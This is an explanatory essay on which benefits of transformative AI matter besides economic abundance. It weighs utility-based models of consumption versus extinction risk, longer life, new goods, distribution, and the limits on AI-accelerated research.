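# Which benefits of transformative AI matter most beyond economic abundance

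## The claim and the terms it depends on

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The term specifies the effect but not the kind of machine that would produce it. Two related terms describe abilities. Artificial general intelligence can do any intellectual task that a person can, and superintelligence far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. LessWrong's *Transformative AI*, a glossary entry on an online forum, also distinguishes between effects and abilities.

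People who build or promote advanced AI often describe its promise as economic abundance, meaning far more goods and services per person than today, produced with far less human work. Some writers think abundance is a small part of what AI could provide. An extra thousand dollars changes little for somebody already rich, and they see more at stake in faster science, longer lives, military power, changes in how governments work, and influence over the long-run future. Others hold that broad economic growth is the main benefit and that the rest depends on it.

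*Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, makes the case for growth. It argues that because the United States spends about 20 times more on labour in general than on labour in research and development (R&D), a machine able to do any job would create most of its economic value in ordinary work such as retail, property sales and IT support. Epoch AI thinks three heads of AI companies put too much weight on research. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, emphasises gains from biology and neuroscience. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind talks of curing all diseases and solving energy. Sam Altman of OpenAI expects the effect on scientific progress to surpass everything else.

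Nearly all of Epoch AI's evidence concerns output and productivity. This is the right evidence for a claim about economic value, but it cannot show that ordinary automation does more good than, say, a cure for cancer, which may be worth far more to patients than it adds to output.

### Two definitions of "transformative"

People disagree partly because "transformative" has two common definitions. Karnofsky (2016) set out the one based on historical comparison in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The post gave background to a plan by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, to make the risks of AI a priority. Karnofsky wanted to know how large a development in AI could conceivably be, and he used the two largest transitions he could think of as his benchmark.

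Since that leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed version. AI would very likely qualify if it met any one of these descriptions:

- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that goes on to drive a transition of that size.
- It could do, at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of the world's wages.
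- It took the form of surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology made of AI, and that technology itself drove the transition.

Only the description about jobs and wages is economic, and Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be a broad term. One of his examples was AI that caused a leap in surveillance by reducing the labour needed to interpret large amounts of data, although he thought that whether this counted as transformative would depend on the details.

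The historical comparison is loose. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) fairly objects that it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would consist of. It also criticizes a definition based on economically useful work, because this gives only a lower bound on the change and raises the problem of what counts as such work.

In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser tried to specify how large a change the term implies. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than the change around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war. He and his colleagues had a change of that size in mind, and he worried that readers were thinking of the far smaller upheaval that people call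 a "fourth industrial revolution". His measures cover how people lived and what they could do, which includes more than economic output.

Ajeya Cotra, another researcher at Open Philanthropy, expressed the comparison as a growth rate. By her figures, world output grew at about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. She therefore defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster than it does now, if people used it wherever it was profitable. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* puts that rate at roughly 20–30% a year. At 20% a year, the world economy would grow to about six times its size in a decade, compared with growth of about a third at 3% a year.

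Cotra's version has the advantage that forecasters can put a date on it and people who disagree can check the figures afterwards. Growth is also a reasonable first proxy, given how much else changed along with output after the industrial revolution.

But adopting the growth definition answers part of the question in advance. By Cotra's test, AI that ended most infectious disease while world output kept growing at 3% would not be transformative, and neither would AI that let one government subdue all the others without making anybody richer. AI capable of driving 30% growth would pass, even if nearly all the new income went to a few thousand owners. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described this as the standard definition and objected that people could lose control of the future before growth speeds up.

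Growth is also not quite the same as abundance, because world output is a total and abundance is an average. Neither measures how wealth is distributed. *post scarcity is bullshit*, a LessWrong post, points out that extreme poverty persists even though the world already has enough for everybody to live decently and about $5,000 can save a life. The post attributes this to competition for money, power and status, which more output would not end. One reader replied that AI could still make the world far better if people handled it really well, but wanted enthusiasts to spell out the benefits and the power structures that would deliver them.

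### What else AI could change

Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, gives a wider list in *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025). It sorted AI's large effects into five kinds to work out which would arrive first. One kind, "epistemic", covers how people find out what is true and decide what to do. The table matches the five kinds to the areas in Amodei's essay. The match is rough because the two lists serve different purposes.

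| Kind of change | Some of Forethought's examples | Nearest area in Amodei's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Faster growth; robots in factories and homes; a scarcity or glut of energy | Economic development and poverty; work and meaning |
| Scientific | Faster medical research; AI that automates AI research | Biology and physical health; neuroscience and mental health |
| Epistemic | Strategic foresight as routine as weather forecasting; personalised misinformation | Part of peace and governance |
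| Power and influence | Mass unemployment; centralised control of armies; better democratic oversight; wide access to dangerous knowledge | Peace and governance |
| Existential | AI systems that may deserve moral consideration; brain emulation; takeover by AI with the wrong goals | None |

The empty cell reflects a deliberate choice by Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He writes about the risks elsewhere; here he sketches what happens if everything goes right. He also leaves out the copying of human minds into software, which he thinks possible in principle but unlikely within the period he covers, the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. He defines powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running in millions of copies.

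His five areas form an argument. The two on biology and the brain are about inventing treatments. The next, on economic development, is about who would get them, because a disease can persist after a cure is invented, and because output per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with about $75,000 in the United States. Peace and governance follows, since people who are healthy and no longer poor can still go to war or live under a dictator. The last area, work and meaning, is about how people will support themselves and find purpose once machines do nearly everything.

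Amodei becomes less confident as he goes on. He is more confident about new technology than about economic growth, because human institutions, such as corrupt or weak governments, constrain the economy. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to advance peace or democracy by default. Any ranking of the benefits has to account for how likely each one is, since a very large gain may be unlikely.

Only one of Amodei's five areas is economic development, and only one of Forethought's five headings is economic, but these counts are weak evidence of how much economic benefits matter. Amodei chose the areas with the most potential to improve human life directly, and set aside robotics, manufacturing and energy to do so. He is still ambitious about economic development. His "dream scenario" has poor countries growing at 20% a year, half of it from better economic decisions and half from the spread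 of new technology. Forethought listed changes, good and bad, without weighing them, so one heading could easily outweigh the other four.

### Three meanings of "matters most"

Weighing these benefits requires a standard, and writers on AI use at least three without always saying which. A benefit may matter most because it adds most to the lives of people now alive, because it does most to decide who holds power and how the long-term future goes, or because it makes the other benefits possible.

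A cheap, one-dose malaria vaccine shows how much these can differ. Amodei explains that malaria has been hard to eradicate partly because patients need treatment each time they catch it, so such a vaccine would help a great deal.

The malaria vaccine ranks near the top when judged by the lives of people now alive, because it would save many of them, especially young children. It ranks low when judged by its effect on power and the long run, because it would not give any government military power or keep any ruler in office. AI-run surveillance would rank far higher on that measure, even though it might not cure anyone. The vaccine ranks somewhere in the middle as a foundation for other gains. Amodei expects that ending malaria, AIDS and parasitic worms would transform productivity, so poor countries would grow faster. But most other gains from AI do not depend on a malaria vaccine, and the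 vaccine itself depends on laboratories, factories, roads and clinics.

So two people can agree on every fact about the vaccine and still disagree about whether it is among the most important things AI could bring. Much of the argument over abundance is a disagreement of this kind. Amodei chose his areas by their direct effect on human life, while Epoch AI argues largely from what a bigger economy makes possible, because a society with far more output can reinvest it and raise productivity further.

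Growth is one of several possible foundations, though. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", things that rational people want whatever else they want. The essay suggests equivalents for whole societies, including material abundance alongside scientific knowledge and technology, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, the ability to gain from trade, and very low levels of catastrophic risk.

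The order of events matters here too. In its 2025 article, Forethought describes a "turbocharged economy", in which AI first speeds up growth across many sectors. This could leave people richer, used to handling AI and more willing to spend on safety, but it could also create a growing class of unemployed people and leave small elites making the key decisions out of public view. If AI instead first improves how people find information, make decisions and coordinate, they will have better tools for whatever comes next, provided the same systems don't mislead them. Forethought leans towards understanding and shaping these epistemic changes early, though it is more confident that the order matters than in its guess about the order.

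### Shared benefits and advantages over others

Protecting one child with the malaria vaccine takes nothing from another, which isn't true of every benefit on these lists. Military superiority means being stronger than someone else, so if every state doubles its strength, none has pulled ahead. Forethought's heading of power and influence includes both kinds of benefit. Citizens can gain better oversight of their government without making citizens elsewhere worse off, but a shift in the balance of power between states has losers by definition.

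Experts differ over which sort AI will mainly produce. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) group their views into three camps in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, while granting that the camps overlap and that many experts hedge. Believers in "dominance" think the first to build superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Believers in "extinction" doubt anyone would hold such an advantage for long, because they expect humanity to lose control of the AI. Believers in "replacement" expect AI to take over much human work and speed up science and growth without overturning the military balance.

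In the replacement camp's view, the main gains are ones that people could in principle share, although it too worries about concentrated wealth and mass manipulation. In the dominance camp's view, the largest gain goes to one party and its victory leaves everyone else worse off. Counting that gain only as a benefit of AI would omit the losses to everyone else.

In practice, a benefit that anyone could share can also give whoever controls it power over others. Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and should offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that support its strategy. If the coalition offered a vaccine on those terms, it would have power over the countries that need the vaccine because it could withhold it.

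The conversion can also run the other way. Amodei defends the coalition's lead as a way to stop autocracies from overpowering democracies, and if he is right, people in a weak allied country would be safer because of an advantage they do not hold. People outside the coalition have less reason to feel reassured. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power", and he doubts whether its political systems are mature enough to use it. But particular companies and governments would hold that power before the rest of humanity, whose share would depend on what those companies and governments chose or were forced to give away.

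## Why extra consumption adds less and less to well-being

The value of economic abundance depends largely on how much less an extra dollar helps a rich person than a poor one. Economists describe this difference with a utility function, a formula that assigns a number to how good a life is at a given level of consumption. Depending on the formula, unlimited wealth can be worth almost any sacrifice or about as much as a modest increase in lifespan.

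The Stanford economist Charles Jones worked through both possibilities in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which was published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024. He asked how large a risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for AI that made it much richer. A more valuable benefit justifies a larger risk, so his answers also let us compare the value of higher consumption with that of longer life.

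### Jones's formula

Jones used a utility function that is standard in macroeconomics:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Here c is a person's consumption in a year and u(c) is how good that year of life is. The risk aversion coefficient, γ (gamma), sets how fast the value of extra consumption falls as a person gets richer. If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. If γ is 2, it is worth a quarter as much, and if γ is 3, an eighth. When γ is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so economists replace the fraction with the natural logarithm of c and call the result log utility.

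The remaining symbol, ū, is a constant. Jones sets the value of being dead at zero, and the fraction is always negative when γ is above 1, so without a positive ū every life would count as worse than death.

Jones estimated ū from what people give up to avoid dying. Americans typically behave as if avoiding a 1% risk of death were worth about $100,000, which puts the value of a statistical life (VSL) at about $10 million. A 40-year-old might live another 40 years, so each year is worth about $250,000. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth slightly more than six times a year's consumption, which Jones rounds to 6.

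The rest is easier to follow if today's average US consumption counts as 1. At that point the value of a year of life is just u(1), so u(1) must equal 6. With γ = 2 the formula is ū − 1/c, which makes ū equal to 7:

u = 7 − 1/c

As consumption (c) grows, 1/c shrinks towards zero, so utility (u) is bounded: it approaches 7 but never exceeds it. Even infinite consumption would raise the value of a year of life only from 6, its value at today's consumption, to 7. Living one sixth longer at today's standard would be worth the same.

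| Consumption (US average today = 1) | Log utility (γ = 1) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 6.9 | just under 6.5 |
| 55 | 10.0 | 6.98 | just under 6.5 |
| Infinite | no limit | 7 | 6.5 |

With γ = 2, doubling consumption once achieves half of the total gain in utility possible from more consumption. With γ = 3, the ceiling on utility is only 6.5. Log utility has no ceiling, and each doubling adds about 0.7 to utility no matter how rich people already are.

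Everything else that makes life good, such as freedom or company, is included in ū, which Jones holds fixed. If peace or better government raised ū from 7 to 8, the gain would be worth as much as infinite consumption, but we can't tell from the formula whether they would. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) makes the related objection to models of this kind that an objective stated only as consumption, total utility or survival leaves much of a good life unspecified.

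### How much risk the gains would justify

In Jones's simpler model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year while people run it, but each year also carries a 1% chance that it kills everyone. Society decides how many years to run it before switching it off for good.

At today's US consumption, a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, so a 1% chance of death is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. Running the AI is worthwhile because it raises consumption by 10%. But life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer. Once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the 1% risk offsets the entire 10% gain, and running the AI is no longer worthwhile.

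With log utility, society should stop after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction is about one in three. With γ = 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has run a 4% risk of extinction. With γ = 3, it should stop after 2.4 years. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss from the risk starts at 12%, and nobody at US living standards should switch the AI on, even with log utility. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up", so the results show how sensitive the answer is to the assumptions and don't estimate the right policy.

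His second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk of extinction. An imaginary planner, who adds up everybody's well-being, either accepts that risk or gives up the AI forever. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100. The table gives the largest risk the planner would accept.

| What AI delivers | Near-log utility (γ = 1.01) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
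|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35.0% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and mortality halved | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and mortality halved | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

With γ = 2, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption barely changes the acceptable risk. If people would otherwise stay at 6 forever, moving to 7 would justify a risk of one in seven. But ordinary growth also moves people towards the ceiling of 7, and at Jones's discount rate it delivers half of the gain anyway, which reduces the justified risk to one in fourteen, or 7.1%. On these assumptions, much of the benefit of AI-driven abundance to a rich country is that it would sooner reach a standard of living it was going to reach eventually.

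With exact log utility (γ = 1), the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists mostly use values of γ above 1. The unappealing implication is a reason to distrust the formula in extreme cases, but it is weak evidence about γ because it isn't based on how people respond to getting richer.

### Why longer life escapes the ceiling

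Halving mortality raises the acceptable risk of extinction from 4.9% to 29.0% when γ is 2. More consumption can only raise the value of each year, which can't exceed 7. Lower mortality adds years worth between 6 and 7 each, and the formula sets no limit on how many. Extinction takes years away, so longer life and extinction are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units".

Cutting the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5% doubles life expectancy to 200. The planner discounts the future, so the second century counts for less than the first, and the total value of the future rises by about a third. Even without any gain in consumption, the planner could then accept a one-in-four chance of losing everything and still break even. Jones's formula gives an acceptable risk of 25.8% if mortality halves while growth stays at its ordinary 2%. Raising growth to 10% as well brings the acceptable risk to 29.0%,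 so longer life accounts for most of it and faster growth adds only about three percentage points.

Jones (2025) observes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that people with high living standards don't need a fourth flat-screen television or a third iPhone, but they could use more years to enjoy what they have.

Giving more weight to the future widens the gap between the risk worth taking for consumption alone and the risk worth taking for consumption plus longer lives. When Jones cuts the discount rate almost to nothing, the acceptable extinction risk for infinite consumption alone falls from 7.1% to 3.1% (with γ = 2), because extinction would destroy a longer and more valuable future. If mortality is also halved, the acceptable risk rises to 91.2%.

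That last figure is a reason for caution about the method. The planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and counting it as worse would lower all the acceptable risks. The planner also counts additional people as a benefit. Births continue at the same rate in the model, so fewer deaths mean a larger population, and part of the apparent gain from longer life comes from there being more people. Someone who cares only about people already alive would not count that part.

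The model also assumes that AI will bring medical progress. Jones reasons that an AI able to produce 10% growth would surely find ways to reduce mortality too. If it mainly produced cheaper goods, the planner would again accept an existential risk of only 4.9%.

### Where the formula fails

With γ = 2, u falls to zero when consumption is one seventh of the US average, or about $5,700 a year. Below that, the formula implies that life is worse than death. At $2,000 a year, roughly output per person in sub-Saharan Africa, u is −13. With γ = 3, u reaches zero at about $11,000. Billions of people have lived on less than this and plainly wanted to go on living.

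*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a formula of the same shape and avoids the problem by requiring consumption to stay above a subsistence level. This is reasonable in a model of rich countries, but it means the formula cannot measure the value of abundance for the world's poor, who have the most to gain from it.

Log utility does better here. Fitted to Jones's figure of 6, it puts the dividing line at about $100 a year. In *Utility Growth and the VSL*, the economist Philip Trammell uses log utility with the dividing line at $1,000, around the global poverty line. With that formula, doubling a $2,000 income does as much good as doubling a $40,000 income, at a twentieth of the cost.

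The figure of 6 is also specific to a rich country. *Population and Welfare* (Adhami, Bils and colleagues, 2024) puts the equivalent factor at nearly 3 on average across countries since 1960. If a year of life is worth three times annual consumption, a 2% yearly risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, and 10% growth is worth it. With a factor of six, the equivalent loss rises to 12% and the AI should stay off. Jones likewise expects people in poor countries to be more willing to gamble for higher living standards. A single decision about AI would apply to people in both rich and poor countries.

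The evidence on γ is mixed. If a coin toss would double a person's consumption on heads and cut it on tails, someone with log utility (γ = 1) would accept any cut smaller than a half. With γ = 2 the limit is a third, and with γ = 3 about a quarter. People don't behave as though they had a single value of γ. Trammell notes in *New Products and Long Term Welfare* that investors who choose bonds over much better-paying shares act as if γ were high. Yet people who expect to be richer later still save for the future, as if γ were low. Jones's formula uses one number for both kinds of behaviour.

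We can also check γ against the value people put on their own lives. If γ is 2, each 1% rise in consumption should raise the dollar value of a year of life by about 2.2%. The slides for Trammell and Jones's *When GDP Misleads* (2026) cite reviews in which the value of a statistical life rises by only 0.7% to 1.5% for each 1% rise in income, and Trammell mentions another estimate of 0.5% to 0.6%. In Jones's formula, these figures correspond to a γ of roughly 0.3 to 1.3.

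Surveys of life satisfaction often show a pattern close to log utility, in which each doubling of income goes with a similar rise in the score. They can't show whether well-being has a ceiling, because their scales have a maximum score.

Taken at face value, this evidence makes abundance more valuable than Jones's results for γ = 2 or 3 suggest. At γ = 1.3, infinite consumption would raise the value of a year from 6 to a ceiling of about 9.3. However, the estimates are hard to interpret because converting them into γ assumes that a given amount of consumption always does the same amount of good, which Trammell thinks is wrong.

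### New goods may raise the ceiling

Trammell imagines a society called the Golden Horde, where horses are the only consumer good. Its economists might well find that each additional horse improves life less than the last, and conclude that well-being has an upper limit. But a middle-class American today seems better off than someone with a million horses and nothing else. The Horde's economists would have mistaken a limit on the benefits of horses for a limit on well-being itself.

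Some new products raise the limit on how much well-being people can get from consumption, because they do things that no quantity of older goods could do. A smartphone does things that no number of horses can, whereas a loaf twice the usual size gives people only what they could already have had by buying two.

In Trammell's model, the utility from each kind of good has its own ceiling, and total utility is the sum across all the kinds available. Using Jones's figures with γ = 2, doubling the number of sufficiently different goods while total consumption stayed the same would raise the value of a year from 6 to 10 and the ceiling from 7 to 14. An infinite quantity of the existing goods would raise the value of a year only from 6 to 7.

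This calculation is too generous because it gives each new good the same value as an old one. For it to hold, the next thousand inventions would have to matter as much as food, shelter and medicine did. People probably meet their most urgent needs first, so later goods may raise the ceiling by less. Still, Jones's ceiling of 7 is based on today's goods, and there is no good reason to assume it will hold once people invent new ones.

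Trammell and Jones looked for evidence in the value of a statistical life (VSL). When people pay more than they used to for the same reduction in the risk of death, either their remaining lives have become better or an extra dollar has become less useful to them. Interest rates help separate the two, because people who expect an extra dollar to be much less useful later need a higher return before they will save it. Using this method, Trammell and Jones estimate that the value of an American's remaining life may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, compared with about a doubling under the usual calculation from consumption. Their preferred explanation is that new and better goods raised the limit on how much well-being consumption can provide.

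The estimate depends heavily on the interest rate. If the correct rate is four percentage points above the rate on short-term US government debt, the fivefold rise becomes a fall of more than half. In the slides' main calculation, all the increase comes before 1980. The value of remaining life then declines by about 0.5% a year until 2024, even though that period brought the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone, the kind of goods that should have raised the ceiling.

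Trammell doubts that figures after 1980 can be compared with the earlier ones, because researchers estimated them by different methods. Without the later figures, the evidence covers only young American men between 1940 and 1980. He also offers explanations that don't involve better lives. People may have come to fear death more after they stopped believing in heaven, or overestimated the dangers of certain jobs. He treats the result as modest support for several of these explanations.

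Even if Trammell is right, the gain comes from inventing new goods, not from having more of the existing ones. He concludes that economists usually undervalue technology that creates new goods relative to technology that makes existing goods cheaper. An AI that ran today's factories at a tenth of the cost would leave people's well-being near the limit of what existing goods can provide.

Medicine shows how closely this argument and Jones's can overlap. Trammell and Jones give the example of Nathan Rothschild, a very rich banker who died of an infection in 1836. No quantity of the goods on sale that year could have saved him. An antibiotic would have been a new good, which supports Trammell's argument. But its value to Rothschild would have been more years of life, which Jones's model already treats as exceptional.

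### Care, attention and time

Abundance may be less trivial than the example of a fourth television suggests. People also consume care and attention, which are expensive because other people have to provide them. If everyone earned about the same, hiring someone for an hour would cost about what one earns in an hour. Few families could afford a private teacher for each child, or round-the-clock care, which takes several people working in shifts.

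Machines could remove that limit. A robot nanny might teach as well as the best human teacher, stay awake all night and give skilled medical care in an emergency. Parents could set how much the robot did and how attached the child became to it. Adults would get back the hours they now spend earning money to pay for such help.

Energy need not be the obstacle. About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere, and capturing 5% to 10% of it would provide more than a million watts per person. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so if computers became as efficient as brains, a million watts could run the equivalent of about 50,000 brains for every person alive.

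Economists count the services people buy as consumption, so Jones's ceiling on well-being from consumption may also apply to care and attention. They may still raise that ceiling, because most families cannot buy constant expert attention today. The very rich, who already employ tutors and nurses, would gain less.

How much extra consumption adds to well-being also depends on whether people accept a machine's attention as equivalent to a person's. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, lists "the human touch", along with natural beaches and historical artifacts, among the goods that might stay in fixed supply after AI automates most production. A parent who wants a child to learn algebra may be delighted with a machine tutor, but a widower who wants his neighbours to visit because they like him has less to gain from a machine companion.

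### Status and the distribution of wealth

Positional goods set a firmer limit. People value these goods, such as social rank or the best house in the street, for being better than what others have. Growth cannot give everyone the best house, even if it improves every house. Trammell leaves this effect out of his comparison with the Golden Horde by multiplying everybody's horses equally, so that nobody gains status over anyone else.

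Positional goods also make the evidence on saving harder to interpret. People may go on wanting money as they get richer because there are new things to buy, or because their neighbours are getting richer too. Trammell discusses models of both kinds, and both can explain why people save as if γ were low. But new goods can make a whole society better off, while people can rise in rank only if others fall. Rich people's desire for more money is therefore poor evidence that more money for everyone would do much good.

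People can compete for status in many different groups. Most care more about their standing among friends, colleagues or fellow choir members than about their position in the world. With more free time, they could join more such groups, and more of them could be good at something the people around them admire. This would not make land in desirable places any less scarce.

Jones's model also leaves out distribution, since it gives everyone the same consumption. Suppose 100 people each consume the US average and AI doubles their total consumption. With γ = 2, an equal split raises each person's utility from 6 to 6.5, a combined gain of 50. If one person gets all the extra consumption, that person's utility rises from 6 to almost 7, and the combined gain is about 1, or 98% less. With log utility the gap is smaller, but an equal split still produces about 15 times the gain.

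Past growth reached many poor people, largely through wages, as employers needed more workers and paid them more. Famines are far rarer in a rich world than in a poor one. AI might weaken the link between growth and wages by doing the work itself. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* cites work by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages might rise, stagnate or collapse during the transition to artificial general intelligence. If wages collapsed, people who owned no part of the machines would depend on falling prices, government payments or charity.

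Falling prices would help, but they may not be enough. Copying a film or software costs almost nothing, yet owners still charge for both because the law lets them control who makes copies. The owner of an AI doctor that is cheap to run could do the same.

Trammell argues that if new goods keep raising the limit on how much well-being consumption can provide, future wealth is worth more than Jones's formula implies. At any one time, though, an extra dollar still helps a poor person far more than a rich one, so Trammell considers redistribution very valuable even when it carries a one-off cost to the economy.

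## Faster science and technology

If extra wealth keeps its value mainly because people invent new things to spend it on, the speed of invention matters a lot. AI could speed up invention by doing the work of researchers. How much it would help depends on how much of the delay in research comes from thinking rather than from building, testing and waiting.

### From hypothesis to finished product

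An AI system that does research supplies the reading, planning, calculating and writing that human researchers do now. That work has to pass through several steps before anyone benefits from it. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses the example of a drug for one kind of cancer. (He is an economist at Northwestern University, not the Charles Jones whose utility formula appeared earlier.) The steps are roughly these:

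1. Hypothesis. Researchers find a mutation that drives the cancer and work out which protein they might block. AI could read everything on the subject and propose far more candidates than a human team.
2. Experiments. Technicians grow cells, treat them with candidate compounds and take measurements. AI could choose the experiments and control laboratory robots, but the cells still take days to grow.
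3. Results. Researchers analyse the data, discover that most of the candidates have failed, and go back to the first step with a better idea.
4. Engineering. Chemists turn a compound that works in a dish into a medicine that is strong enough, has tolerable side effects and suits mass production.
5. Deployment. The drug goes through trials in people, regulators approve it, factories make it and doctors learn to prescribe it.

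Researchers usually go round the first three steps many times, so a slow experiment delays the project on every round.

Amodei imagines AI as a "virtual biologist" that runs this whole process, including the experiments, by operating robots or telling people what to do. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks such discoveries could come ten times as often with many more talented researchers. His best example is CRISPR. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind it, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

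That delay suggests that good ideas were scarce, but we know about CRISPR because somebody eventually noticed it. We can't tell from one overlooked discovery how many others remain, though Amodei guesses there are hundreds.

### A century of progress in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a Forethought paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could fit a hundred years of technological progress into ten. They first compare the growth of human and AI research labour. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the number of AI systems of a given ability that companies could run grows about 25-fold. This is because the available computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and the amount each system needs falls about tenfold.

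Suppose AI now does one ten-thousandth as much research as people do. If that amount grew 25-fold each year, AI would catch up in less than three years, and a year later it would be doing 25 times as much as all human researchers.

This only works if the systems can do nearly all the thinking that research requires. Even a million copies of a program could not replace a scientist if the program can't tell a promising experiment from a pointless one. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore start their main calculation at the point where AI matches human researchers in nearly all cognitive work. They consider it fairly likely that AI will reach this point within a decade or two.

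Making ten times as much progress takes far more than ten times the research effort, because researchers find the easier ideas first and people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to grow 600-fold over the decade. They round this up to 1,000-fold, then multiply by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, which brings the total to 10,000-fold.

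| | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Human research effort | 1.04 times | 1.5 times |
| Effort needed for a century of progress | about 2 times | 600 times |
| The same, allowing for slow experiments | about 2.5 times | 10,000 times |
| AI research effort, cautious case | 5 times | 10 million times |
| AI research effort, fast case | 25 times | 100 trillion times |

In the cautious case, AI reaches human level just as companies run out of electricity for larger training runs, and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Growth in research effort is still a thousand times the higher requirement. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not if companies keep scaling up AI.

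The allowance for slow experiments is the weakest number in the table because it multiplies the required effort by ten, which assumes that enough extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of something else. If an experiment must run for a year, even 10 million times the effort will not shorten it.

### What intelligence alone cannot speed up

Amodei, who is optimistic about research, lists five things that limit what intelligence can do:

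- The outside world moves at its own speed. Animals don't age faster because a scientist is clever, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are too chaotic to predict. Even very powerful AI could forecast the paths of three bodies pulling on one another only slightly further ahead than today's computers.
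- People set limits, through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. Supersonic flight worked technically, but regulation and public fears restricted it.
- Physical laws are absolute. Nothing travels faster than light, and chips can hold only so many transistors.

He expects AI to find ways around many of these over time. For instance, it might develop a way to learn from cells in a dish what biologists now learn from live animals.

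A simple example shows how much the slow parts matter. Suppose a project takes two years, one for thinking and one for experiments. If AI makes the thinking instant, the project still takes a year, so it runs only twice as fast. Making the AI a million times more intelligent would not save another day. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Here p is the share of time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets. When p is one half and s is infinite, the speed-up is 2. A century of progress in a decade is a speed-up of 10, so thinking would have to take up at least 90% of the time, or the experiments would have to get faster too.

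Benjamin Jones has a model that predicts larger gains, in which a laboratory can use the money it saves on thinking to buy more equipment and hire more technicians. If half its budget goes on thinking and AI makes that free, progress becomes four times as fast. The speed doubles because thinking no longer holds up the work, and doubles again because the experiments get twice the money.

The table gives the results for a laboratory that spends a third of its budget on things other than labour. It assumes that AI is infinitely productive at whatever it does, so these are upper limits.

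| Tasks that AI takes over | Speed-up in progress |
|---|---|
| Half of what machines already do | 1.44 times |
| Everything machines already do | 2.25 times |
| That, plus a quarter of what people do | 4 times |
| That, plus half of what people do | 9 times |
| That, plus 90% of what people do | 225 times |

On these assumptions, the share of tasks that AI can do matters more than how well it does them. The assumed strength of the bottlenecks comes from an earlier study of hundreds of scientific fields, but that study compared human researchers with one another, not with machines. Jones, an economist, also points out that a computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet progress in economics has not sped up nearly as much.

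A laboratory with more money can buy more microscopes, but it cannot finish a five-year study of patients in one year. Amdahl's law applies to such work, because the steps that cannot be sped up limit how much faster the whole project can go.

Epoch AI judged that only six of 14 tasks medical scientists do require abstract reasoning alone, including just one of the five most important. This probably understates what AI could take over, because the other eight tasks include planning and directing studies, which Amodei's virtual biologist could do by giving people instructions. But a person or machine would still have to handle the toxic materials and prepare the tissue samples.

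MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the most informative experiments, replace some of them with simulations, and eventually have robots carry out the rest. They also point out that total progress is an average across fields, so even if medicine and particle physics didn't advance at all, mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance enough to bring the total to a century's worth of progress.

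That last reply defends the forecast but makes it less valuable, because people could get a hundred years of progress in mathematics in a decade and still have today's cancer drugs.

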